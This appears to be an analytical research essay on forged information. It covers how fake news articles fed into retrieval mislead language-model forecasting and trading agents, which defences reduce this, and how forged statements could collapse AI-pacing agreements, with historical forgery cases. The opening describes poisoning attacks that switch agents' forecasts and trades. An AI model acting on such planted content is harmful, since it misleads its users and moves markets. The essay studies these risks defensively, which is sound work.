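Separating the archive works because one false article can reach only one of the eight forecasts, and one forecast cannot move the median. The protection weakens as false articles reach more of the forecasts. Each of the two defences failed against modest changes to the attack, and the combination began to fail at 16 false articles, when 18% of opposing forecasts switched. Only someone who controls the archive can divide it, so a system that searches the open web has to rely on the filter.

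In a cheaper variant by Lu and Zhang, the system made one forecast from each article and took the median. This cut the effect of a single false article to about the level of chance and also improved ordinary forecasts. Part of the gain came from correcting their small models' tendency to give higher probabilities the more articles they read, so better models might gain less. A list of approved publishers also worked until Lu and Zhang put approved names on the false articles, so such a list needs proof of where an article came from, such as a signature.

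Wang and Saxena suggest limiting how much one unconfirmed report can change an agent's holdings. They didn't measure the limit's effect, but it seems the most promising of these ideas for trading because it doesn't require the model to recognise a lie.

### From changed decisions to changed prices

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena tested an agent that traded at historical prices its own orders could not move, so they did not simulate a crash. One false item made little difference to the agent's account. In a longer campaign of false good news, each item led the agent to commit about $16,000 of the $20,000 it could spend. It ended up $1,309 better off on average, mostly because one stock happened to rise.

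A price moves only if enough agents act together, and Wang and Saxena treat the number of agents as an unknown. They argue that thousands of agents reading the same feed could trade in the same direction at once. As evidence, they report that the same false items changed the decisions of four models from three companies in 46–72% of trials. That is a strong common tendency, but real agents differ in what they own, when they check the news and what their owners allow.

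There seems to be no published figure for the share of trading done by language-model agents. The best available numbers come from the brokerage app Robinhood (2026), which reports that more than 150,000 customers have opened accounts for AI agents since May and that agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 uses a day per account, presumably mostly requests for prices and other data. In September Robinhood announced agents built into the app itself and described them as "coming soon", although Roberts (2026) reported the news under the headline *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*.

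If all 150,000 accounts were as large as Wang and Saxena's test account and acted on one false story at once, they would place orders worth $2.4 billion, which is a rough upper limit. Traders exchanged shares worth between $100 million and $240 million in the 16 minutes of the Emulex collapse. If 1% of the accounts reacted, the orders would come to $24 million, which could matter for a small company but hardly for Nvidia. The real accounts may be much smaller. Robinhood's built-in agents will ask the customer to approve each trade unless the customer turns that setting off. A customer may still approve a trade because the agent's explanation describes the false event as fact.

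A trading halt like the one in Audience shares would stop agents as well as people, and other traders can buy when a price looks wrong. A company can also deny the story, but neither Zhang and Stadie nor Wang and Saxena tested how a model responds to a denial. The two opposing articles come closest to such a test, and they produced confident forecasts in either direction.

None of the researchers showed the same articles to people, but human readers of fake articles on Seeking Alpha couldn't spot them either, so a language model may be no more gullible than an ordinary investor. But it can act when fewer people are watching. Robinhood plans to let agents run strategies overnight and, if regulators agree, to open weekend trading in some American shares early next year. Investors would then have less time to read a Saturday announcement like Amodei's before trading began.

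The results on political questions may matter more for AI agreements than those on share prices. A company or government could ask a forecasting system whether a rival will keep to a promised pause. There may be little genuine news about the pause, and a forged announcement would closely match the question. There is no public evidence that AI developers or governments rely on forecasting systems in this way.

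## When could a forged statement break an agreement to slow AI development?

A share price can recover once traders learn that a notice was forged, because the company's value hasn't changed. An agreement to slow AI development may not recover so easily. Each party keeps to it partly because it expects the others to, and a forged statement can change that expectation. If the parties restart work as a result, each has genuine evidence that the others are racing.

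### Two developers who would rather both wait

Suppose two developers, A and B, have agreed to hold back their next models. Each can keep to the agreement or race. The table gives the value of each outcome to the developer choosing the row, with higher numbers being better.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both developers most prefer that both hold back, because racing is dangerous. The worst outcome for either is to hold back alone and be left behind. In this situation, which game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to, and to defect otherwise.

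Suppose A believes B will hold back with probability q. Holding back earns A an average of 4q, and racing earns 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Holding back is better when 4q is greater than 2 + q, or when q is above 2/3. This is the trust threshold, the probability of the other side's cooperation above which cooperating is the better choice.

The threshold depends on two differences in the table. If the other side races, A loses 2 by holding back (0 instead of 2). If the other side holds back, A gains 1 by doing the same (4 instead of 3). The threshold is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what these outcomes are worth to a real developer.

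*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to AI companies and concludes that mutual cooperation becomes more likely when thresholds fall or trust rises. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies it to states racing to build superintelligence, and argues that a state would have reason to break an arms control agreement only if it believed another state was breaking it. The threshold also falls as a race gets worse relative to cooperation. If the table valued both racing at 0.5 instead of 2, A would lose only 0.5 by holding back against a racer, and the threshold would drop to 1/3.

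### How convincing must the message be?

Now A sees a message saying that B has resumed training. A multiplies the odds that B is racing by the message's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the message is if its claim is true than if it is false. A message with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way and should leave A's odds unchanged.

A stops holding back when its trust in B falls below 2/3, which is when the odds that B is racing reach 1 to 2. If A's trust was 0.9 before the message, those odds were 1 to 9, so the message has to be 4.5 times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. If A's trust was only 0.7, the odds were 3 to 7 and a ratio of about 1.17 is enough, so even weak evidence can break the agreement.

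| A's trust before the message | Likelihood ratio needed to break the agreement | False messages must appear in fewer than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 1% of honest cases |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.17 | 43% |

A forged message can lead A to race even if A thinks the message is probably false. Suppose A is 90% confident that B is keeping the agreement, and the message is five times as likely to appear if B is racing as if B is not. The message then raises A's estimate of the probability that B is racing from 10% to about 36%, and A races because being left behind would be so harmful.

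The last column of the table assumes that a real breach produces such a message half the time, perhaps through a leak or a departing employee. If A's trust in B is 0.9, the message breaks the agreement only if it appears in fewer than about 11% of the cases in which B is honest (0.5 divided by 4.5). That 11% includes rumours and honest misreports as well as forgeries, because A can't tell them apart when the message arrives.

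Forgeries therefore work best when they are rare. If false messages appear in 5% of honest cases, the ratio is 10, A's trust falls to 47%, and A races. If they appear in 20% of honest cases, the ratio is 2.5, A's trust falls to 78%, and A keeps holding back. But A will then also hold back when the message is true, which leaves it with 0 instead of 2. A developer that planned to cheat might welcome forged reports of its own cheating beforehand.

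All this assumes that A knows how often false messages appear. Nobody has a record of that rate for announcements that a rival has resumed a paused training run. The first convincing forgery would reach people who had never seen one, so they might well underestimate the rate. The ratio also depends on the channel, because a developer's official account rarely carries false statements. A post from a hijacked official account would therefore have a much higher ratio than the same words from a lookalike account.

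### A report that its subject knows is false

Suppose instead that the forged report says A has resumed training. A knows this is false, but it can still worry about how B will respond.

Suppose A thinks there is a probability r that B will believe a false report about A and react by racing. If A's trust in B was 0.9, it falls to 0.9(1 − r), which is below 2/3 once r exceeds about 26%. If A's trust was 0.7, r need only exceed about 5%. Even if A had been certain that B would hold back, an r above one in three would be enough. Trust of 0.99 therefore gives A little protection against a false report about itself, although it protects A very well against a false report about B.

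B may likewise suspect that the report is a forgery, but also that A is now worried about B's reaction and is about to race. Both could abandon the agreement even if neither believes the report.

A could tell B that the report is false, but Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows why even that can fail in theory. Two players would gain by taking a risky action together in only one of two situations, and only the first player learns which situation they are in. If it is the one where they would gain, her computer automatically emails the other player. His computer confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops. Rubinstein proved that however many messages get through, perfectly rational players still won't take the risky action.

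The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through an example with two players called Lizzi and Joanna. The first situation has a probability of 0.51 and the second 0.49, and Lizzi sends a message only in the second. The argument also works with the developers' payoffs, if racing is always best in the first situation and the table above applies in the second:

1. Joanna has received nothing. Either they are in the first situation or Lizzi's message got lost. If one message in a hundred goes missing, the first situation is about 99% likely, so Joanna races.
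2. Lizzi has sent a message and heard nothing back. Either her message got lost or Joanna's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. So Lizzi puts the chance that Joanna is holding back at slightly under one half. That is below 2/3, and she races.
3. Joanna has received one message, replied and heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that Lizzi never got the reply, in which case Lizzi races, so Joanna races too.

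The same reasoning applies after ten messages or a thousand. Each player knows more and more about what the other knows, but the situation never becomes common knowledge. *Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds when the timing of messages is more realistic, and when there are more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The parties to an AI agreement could easily meet this way, with several developers and two governments gathering in different combinations.

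The argument requires a trust threshold of at least one half, a weakness that matters for AI. If racing is so dangerous that the threshold is 1/3, then trust of slightly under one half is enough, and Lizzi can hold back after sending a single message. The players must also be certain of each other's perfect rationality, certain of each other's certainty, and so on without end. Few executives think about their rivals in this way, and one phone call between people who know each other would probably settle most false reports. The email game poorly predicts what they would do, but it explains why a private denial is less useful than one that everybody sees and knows the others have seen. A public denial has this advantage only if people accept that it is genuine, and a successful forgery has just given them a reason to doubt it.

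### A message from someone who wants a conflict

In Rubinstein's game, the messages are honest and the only problem is that some get lost. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström studied a sender who wants conflict. Two players each choose a hawkish or a dovish action, and each privately knows how bad being hawkish would be for them. Some players would always be hawkish, some never would, and moderates do whatever they expect the other player to do. If racing is the hawkish action, the two developers in the table above exactly fit the definition of a moderate.

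The third party is a "provocateur" who wants player A to be hawkish and player B to be dovish, and everybody knows this. The provocateur also knows A's true cost, as a political insider might, but can only send a public message. It isn't obvious why anyone would listen to a costless message from someone whose aims are known.

In equilibrium, the provocateur sends the message only when A is wavering, meaning that A would be dovish if left alone but would turn hawkish out of fear of B. So B learns from the message that A is about to turn hawkish, and B turns hawkish too unless being dovish is always best for B. The provocateur then deliberately exploits the second-order problem. A learns nothing about itself from the message, but it sees that B has heard it, and A turns hawkish because B will.

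Every type of each player would be better off without the provocateur. Even his silence does damage, because B can infer from it that A isn't one of the waverers who would have been dovish if left alone. Baliga and Sjöström give Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped set off the Second Intifada, as an example of a provocateur's message.

The two players can't simply agree to ignore the provocation, partly because each would like the other to calm down regardless of his own plans. An appeal for calm is therefore weak evidence of the speaker's intentions. A leader who doesn't respond may also look weak and lose office, and an AI company's chief executive might have a similar worry about shareholders.

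Unlike this provocateur, a forger has an unknown identity and unknown aims, and probably knows much less about how A would react. Baliga and Sjöström also consider an uninformed provocateur, whose provocation is more likely to benefit him when tension is already high. When tension is low, B may turn hawkish while A stays dovish, which is the opposite of what he wants. Based on the likelihood ratios, an agreement at 0.7 trust is also a much easier target than one at 0.9.

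Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2017), in *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, tested a game of this kind in a laboratory. Hawkish messages from the third party made hawkish choices more likely, and dovish messages made them less likely. The third parties did not send their messages strategically, and the subjects' responses barely depended on what the third party stood to gain. Evdokimov and Garfagnini attribute the messages' effect to their creating a focal point, an outcome people settle on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it too.

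Subjects in the laboratory hardly discounted messages from a suspicious source when they knew the sender's incentives, which is worrying for anyone relying on people to do so. Encouragingly, calming messages also worked in the laboratory, although in Baliga and Sjöström's theory a peace-loving third party has no influence when players copy the aggression they expect. However, laboratory choices are very different from a board's decision about whether to restart a training run.

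### If each side is tempted to cheat

The assurance game may understate AI developers' incentive to race. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, A would do better by racing even if it were certain that B would hold back. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust can't sustain an agreement. The parties would keep to it only if cheating had consequences, so each would have to watch for signs of cheating, which a forger could fake, and respond to them.

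Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a similar difficulty in a 1984 model of cartels. Firms agree to restrict output, but each sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm cheats and also when demand is weak. The firms can sustain the agreement by returning to ordinary competition for a fixed time whenever the price drops below a set level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every firm knows that weak demand caused the drop. They return to competition anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

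In a pacing agreement run this way, a forged report would have the same effect as weak demand in Green and Porter's model. The parties might have to respond to it even if they were fairly sure nobody had cheated. Forgery would also be worse than weak demand, which comes at random times, because a forger can send the next report just as the last punishment ends. However, developers can investigate a report afterwards, while the firms in the model can't check what happened to demand.

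Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-seeking AI firms that each choose how fast to develop. Both face a risk of disaster whenever the more advanced firm's models exceed what safety research can handle. The firms race when this risk is low and pace their development when it is high. In between, either can be an equilibrium, and a change in expectations could move the firms from one to the other. One way to sustain pacing is a "grim trigger", under which both firms race forever after any departure from the agreed path.

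The firms in the model see each other's progress accurately, though sometimes with a delay, so neither abandons the agreement by mistake. If a forged signal that both firms acted on appeared in 5% of quarters, a grim trigger, which ends the agreement permanently after one apparent violation, would end it after 20 quarters, or five years, on average. If the firms instead raced for one quarter after each forgery and then went back to pacing, they would spend only about one quarter in 21 racing. The agreement would survive forgeries much better under this milder rule, but the rule would deter cheating less.

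Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds some room for avoiding mistakes over forged statements. It models a pause between a leading country and a follower, both tempted to advance in secret. With its illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an undetected advance 3.2 and an open race 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the other side has about a 32% chance of detecting it in time, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is roughly 2.5.

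Gan assumes that every finding is true, and so doesn't consider forgeries. But if catching a third of breaches is enough to deter them, a country can ignore weak reports and restart development only on evidence that would be very hard to fake. Gan points out, however, that a country that cheated anyway would still get away with it 68% of the time.

### Is there time to check?

Probably the best objection to the idea that a forged statement could break an agreement is that training a frontier model takes months. A developer that hears of a breach therefore has time to check whether the report is true before it restarts. If it can do so quickly, a forged statement achieves very little.

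Gan's scenario gives a rough way to measure this. A follower that starts six months behind needs about 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Suppose A can wait a month, learn for certain whether B is racing, and then do whatever is best. If B is racing, A loses about a twelfth of what it would lose by never responding, or 0.17 in the table's units. If B is honest, A keeps the 4 it would have lost by racing at once. Waiting is then better than racing at once whenever A's trust is above 1/7, or about 14%.

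A needs 67% trust to hold back indefinitely, but only 14% to hold back until the check is done. If A starts with 90% trust, the message would make it race immediately only if the message were 54 times as likely to appear if its claim were true as if it were false, and few forgeries would be that convincing.

The window shrinks during Gan's pause, though, because both countries keep adding chips. A country advancing in secret therefore needs less time to catch up: 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 after two, down from 12. With 5.7 months left, a one-month check gives a threshold of about 26%, and a three-month check gives one of about 51%. Fudenberg and Koh's hidden progress also uses up some of the time, because a breach may be months old before anybody reports it.

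A developer also needs less trust in its rival if it can restart quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) analyzes an agreement's stability in terms of how much the first defector gains. If A can respond so fast that holding back alone is worth 1.5 instead of 0, A's trust threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

The argument from time holds only if A can find out whether B has broken the agreement, and asking B does little to settle that. While it waits, A might also reserve chips or move researchers back from safety work as a precaution, and B might hear of this and mistake it for a real breach. Politicians can commit themselves within hours of a headline, as Trump's posts show. The months a training run takes are good protection for an agreement only if its parties can find out what the others are doing.

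### Inspections instead of statements

The most thorough proposal for inspections comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe a treaty led by the United States and China that would work roughly like this:

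- The treaty bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a little less than some near-frontier models already use. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 top-end AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities.
- Inspectors have continuing physical access to the chips, at least until chips can reliably report their own use.
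- Governments look for undeclared chips through supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work, challenge inspections and whistleblowers.
- Governments also check on banned research, partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it.

Under such a treaty, a forged announcement that a company had resumed a training run at a known data centre would hardly matter, because inspectors could check. A clever forger would instead claim that the run was at a secret site, which inspectors at declared sites couldn't disprove. Because Scher and colleagues expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, they want to track down existing chips instead of relying on voluntary declarations. The whistleblower programme could also receive forged tips, though a false tip would lead to an inspection before it led to a race.

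Research is harder to inspect than hardware because a new training method can fit in a notebook. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses this problem and classes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations because of their expertise and resources. A forged report that a laboratory had made a forbidden discovery would therefore be among the hardest to refute. The MIRI treaty currently has no political backing, as its authors acknowledge.

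Less ambitious checks concern how companies use their computing power. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular reports, checked by outside auditors, of how much goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Dean and Larsen (2026) develop the idea in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, with examples in which pacing cuts the share of computing power a company spends on making models more capable from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An audit that accurate could refute a forged claim that a company had gone back to full speed, but not a claim that it was cheating a little.

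The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes are the closest thing to inspectors that exists now. He compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's own employees. They could help counter a forgery even if they were far from perfect. In the earlier case, a false message cut A's trust in B from 90% to 47%. An all-clear from B's evaluators would bring that trust back above 2/3 if it were at least about 2.2 times as likely when B is honest as when it isn't. Evaluators who missed 40% of breaches and gave an honest company its all-clear 95% of the time would meet that threshold. They would also help with false reports about A, since A would know that B could ask A's evaluators.

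Whether outside evaluators could help expose a forged statement depends on what they may see and say. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. He welcomes this but says it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, suggests that evaluators should verify or falsify developers' safety claims and that the results should be public. That is a sensible way to check developers' own claims, but a forger makes claims the developer never made. To help with those, evaluators would need to know about every large training run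 and be free to comment within hours, and their comments could also be forged.

### Distrust and the missing cases

Another objection is that forgeries are a minor problem compared with existing distrust. If A's trust in B is below 2/3, there is no agreement for a forger to break. If it is only just above 2/3, almost any bad news will end the agreement, and a forgery would only end it sooner. A forgery makes a difference of its own only when A trusts B enough for the agreement to survive ordinary gossip, and the forged message is stronger evidence than that gossip.

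It is also unclear whether developers are in an assurance game. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes four possible "worlds" for a leading country and a lagging one, depending on how bad each thinks losing control of AI would be. Coordination is the barrier only in the world called Trust. In another, the leader would rather pause but the laggard would rather race to close the gap, so a false report that the laggard was racing would only describe early what it was going to do anyway.

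Statements from people in the industry don't settle which game developers are playing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to experts, no company could credibly slow down alone. In the comments on *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Both remarks concern a developer that expects others to race, and in both games such a developer would race too. The games differ in what it would do if it were sure the others had stopped. Amodei's claim that coordinated pacing would buy time without sacrificing commercial advantage suggests an assurance game, but his company had just proposed the plan.

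There seems to be no documented case of a forged statement breaking an agreement to slow AI development. This is weak evidence of safety, because developers have not yet agreed on any limit to their speed. OpenAI paused in August, but it did so because of worries about its own models, so a false report about a rival would have had no obvious bearing on the pause. A company that restarted work because of a false report might also prefer to give some other reason.

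## What have forged messages done in international crises?

People have forged statements by presidents, ministers and generals during wars and near-wars, and some recipients acted on them within hours. These are the closest recorded cases to a forged statement breaking an agreement between rivals. They are hard to interpret because a forger usually exploits an existing dispute, which might have gone the same way without the forgery.

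### The call to Pakistan's president

Gunmen attacked Mumbai on 26 November 2008, and India blamed a Pakistani militant group. Late on 28 November, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's external affairs minister. Staff were supposed to note the caller's number and what he wanted, check with diplomats at the foreign ministry and the high commission, and then call him back. Instead, they put him straight through. Zardari was conciliatory, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted at once against the people behind the attack.

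Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. The government sent a special plane to Delhi for the foreign minister, who was already booked on a scheduled flight that evening. A senior security official told journalists that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border.

The correction came through Washington, after Pakistani officials phoned Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, among others. NDTV, drawing on Rice's memoir, reports that she panicked when she couldn't reach Mukherjee, although for two days Indian officials had been telling her something quite different from the Pakistani account. When she reached him in the middle of the night, he told her he had not spoken to Zardari. By late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the call, the alarm had passed. In a statement carried by Outlook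 India, Mukherjee wrote that he had heard of his supposed threat from "friends from third countries".

The governments' accounts conflicted for some time. A diplomat who knew of the calls told Reuters, in a report carried by RFE/RL, that Dawn's story was true. Pakistan's information minister, Sherry Rehman, insisted that staff had verified the call and that nobody could reach the president without several identity checks, as Dawn (2008) reported the next day. On 1 December, three days after the hoax, an Indian foreign ministry official told the US embassy in Delhi that the minister, Mukherjee, really had made the call. India's national security adviser denied it the same day, and the embassy eventually believed him, according to a diplomatic cable published by Scoop.

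Some Pakistani officials suspected somebody in India's foreign ministry, because their caller ID records showed a Delhi number. A year later, investigators told Dawn that the caller was Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant jailed in Pakistan after the murder of the American journalist Daniel Pearl. They said Sheikh used a smuggled phone with a British SIM card and had first called Mukherjee's office, posing as Zardari. Indian officials began to check and told him the minister would get back to him. The investigators concluded that the Delhi number came from this check.

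Sheikh then got through to Zardari and to Pakistan's army chief, but American security checks kept him from reaching Rice. The army's spokesman said he couldn't believe the army chief had taken such a call, and the rest of the account depends on unnamed investigators. If they were right, one man tried the same trick on four offices in one night, and it failed at both offices known to have checked who was calling. His success seems to have depended on offices skipping their procedures rather than on the quality of the forgery.

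The timing suggests that the call led to the Saturday patrols, though nobody would have believed the call without the Mumbai attacks, and Pakistan might have raised its alert that weekend anyway. The patrols were themselves risky, because Indian commanders could have seen them without knowing the reason for them.

### Nuclear threats that nobody made

In December 2016 a website called AWD News published a story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent ground troops to Syria. Dawn pointed out that the headline attributed the threat to the current minister, while the first paragraph named Moshe Ya'alon, who no longer held the post. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel "forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too".

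Israel's defence ministry denied the next day that anyone had made the reported statement. A retired Pakistani diplomat complained that Asif should have consulted the foreign ministry first, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative records that Asif deleted the tweet, and adds that the same mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. The Express Tribune later reported that the news site ThinkProgress had linked AWD News to an influence campaign run from Iran. There was no crisis between Israel and Pakistan at the time for the forgery to worsen.

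In August 2026, while the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, President Trump stopped all attacks to give peace talks a chance. Three days later, on 5 August, an anonymous Indian account on X with 175,000 followers posted an invented quotation in which Ahmad Vahidi, commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, vowed not to give up nuclear ambitions while Israel and the United States had nuclear weapons. The post had a cartoonish AI-generated mushroom cloud and mistakes in its English spelling and grammar. These details come from *伊朗在研制核弹* (Phoenix 凤凰网, 2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation.

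The claim grew stronger as people repeated it. The English-language account of Israel's Channel 14 called it the first direct admission by a senior Iranian official that Iran was developing a bomb, though the channel's Hebrew newsroom had not reported it. That evening Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said in a speech that Vahidi had declared Iran's intention "to continue developing nuclear weapons". Fox News and the US senator Rick Scott then repeated the claim. Ynet's *How a fake Iranian nuclear quote reached Netanyahu* (2026) also describes how the quotation went back to India as news from the "Israeli media". The same kind of circular confirmation helped spread the false tariff headline in 2025.

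Ynet searched for a speech, video, transcript or news agency report and found none. An unnamed source in the Tehran Times denied the quotation, and Iran's foreign ministry later called it a lie. Nair reports in *How An Indian Social Media Post Became A Fake Iran Nuke Claim* that Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, had shared the claim and then deleted his post.

Nobody has identified who invented the quotation. Darren Linvill, who tracks disinformation at Clemson University, told The New York Times that it was clearly designed to wreck the peace talks. The timing supports him, but a second Indian account, which copied the quotation in Hindi two hours later, had published a similar invented quotation from Vahidi a week earlier, before Trump stopped the attacks. These accounts may have been producing anti-Iranian material all along, and one item happened to spread.

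The talks were in trouble even without the quotation. The two governments missed their 60-day deadline in mid-August, and Just Security's *Early Edition* (2026) noted that leaders on both sides had been saying for weeks that the deal had basically collapsed. Netanyahu had long claimed that Iran was determined to build a bomb. He used the quotation in one speech, but there is no sign that it changed his mind.

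The quotation was one of many falsehoods. *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) had listed 151 false claims about the war by 28 August, most of them favourable to Iran. Other incidents were never clearly explained. In June, Iranian state television showed a simulated nuclear explosion over a city, and many viewers assumed that hackers had done it. The broadcaster blamed an editing error, according to The Week's *Iranian state media airs nuclear blast simulation footage, then issues clarification* (2026). That may well be true, but a broadcaster that had been hacked might prefer to give the same explanation.

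### The hacked Qatari news agency

Early on 24 May 2017, intruders posted fabricated remarks by Qatar's emir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, on the website and Twitter feed of the state-run Qatar News Agency. The remarks praised the Palestinian group Hamas and called Iran an "Islamic power", which was bound to anger Saudi Arabia. Qatar's government immediately announced that hackers had broken into the agency, but Saudi and Emirati media carried the remarks anyway, according to The New Arab's *Qatar news agency hacked as fake news war explodes*. On 5 June, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut diplomatic and transport links with Qatar.

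The forged remarks came from a genuine channel that had been hijacked, and the Gulf states rejected Qatar's explanation. They had 12 days to investigate, whereas Zardari's staff had a single night. The Washington Post, as summarised by The Jerusalem Post, reported that US intelligence officials had learned that senior Emirati officials discussed the hack the day before it happened. It was unclear whether the Emirates had carried it out or paid someone else to, and the Emirati ambassador called the report false. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* (2017) nevertheless lists the Emirates as the suspected sponsor. If the US officials were right, at least one government that acted on the forgery knew it was false.

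The blockade had many causes besides the forgery. BuzzFeed News' *Here's Why The Hell Everyone Is Talking About Qatar Lately* (2017) explained that Saudi Arabia accused Qatar of backing the Houthi rebels, whom the Saudis were fighting in Yemen, and that Al Jazeera, the news network Qatar funds, had made many enemies in the region. *Qatar marks one year since QNA hack* (2018), from Qatar's Government Communications Office, calls the false remarks a pretext. In a separate statement responding to NBC News, the same office counts 13 hostile opinion articles in American and online publications over six weeks from late April, which would put the start of the campaign about a month before the hack. Qatar is not a neutral source, but a victim trying to blame everything on hackers would be unlikely to offer evidence that makes the forgery look less important.

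The blockade would probably have happened in some form without the false remarks, but they may have determined its timing and made it easier to defend in public. It lasted until January 2021, and the denial on the first morning did not shorten it. A trader who sells shares on a forged notice has a financial reason to check whether it is false, but the four governments had no such reason to correct themselves.

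### The surrender video and the cloned voice

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers posted an AI-generated deepfake video in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. They put it on the website of the newspaper Segodnya and ran a summary in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24, according to Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). Meta removed the video from its platforms.

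The deepfake video of Zelensky surrendering failed because the face sat crudely on a motionless body and Zelensky quickly replied himself, according to John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, in Fortune (2022). He warned against assuming that future fakes would be so badly made. Ukraine's government had also announced two weeks earlier that Russia might try this, as The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* notes. A better video might not have done much more, because soldiers don't usually take orders from television and can ask an officer. There seem to be no reports of any unit surrendering because of the fake.

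In June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging app Signal with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to copy the voice of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. CBS News' *'Unknown actor' using AI to impersonate Rubio*, which quotes the State Department's cable to all its posts, lists the targets as three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. At least two of them received voicemails, and one received a text inviting them to talk on Signal. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) dates the cable to 3 July, a little over two weeks after the account was opened.

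Goldman (2025) points out that there is no public evidence that the forged Rubio messages fooled any of their targets. That is less reassuring than the public failure of the Zelensky video, because the Rubio messages were private, the State Department hasn't named the recipients, and a foreign minister who had been fooled would have little reason to say so.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

False claims spread on both sides when India and Pakistan fought in May 2025. One was a fabricated announcement, a deepfake in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to regret the loss of two fighter jets. Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, documented that news outlets published the admission and then deleted their reports. Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, confirmed that the clip was fake (Chatterjee, 2025, *Video Of Pakistan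 Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*).

The bigger stories were rumours. A WhatsApp message about a coup in Pakistan and the arrest of its army chief reached a journalist, then X, then major Indian news channels. There had been no coup, and the army chief was soon promoted, according to Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan*. Other channels announced that Karachi had been destroyed and Pakistan's prime minister had surrendered. An Indian security official told The Washington Post that spreading misinformation had been a deliberate tactic, according to Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026).

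The false report that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest was unlikely to fool Pakistan's generals. Indian fact-checkers interviewed for the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* thought the television channels were addressing domestic viewers. If so, the danger was that a public told it was winning would make it harder for the government to accept a ceasefire. But the fighting ended after four days, and nobody seems to have shown that the false reports prolonged it.

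### Do people believe fake video more than fake text?

Three of the forgeries that reached a minister or head of government, in 2016, 2017 and 2026, were plain text or close to it, and the 2008 hoax was an ordinary phone call. Both AI imitations aimed at decision-makers seem to have failed. Six cases are too few to prove anything, but experiments also give little support to the idea that video is uniquely persuasive.

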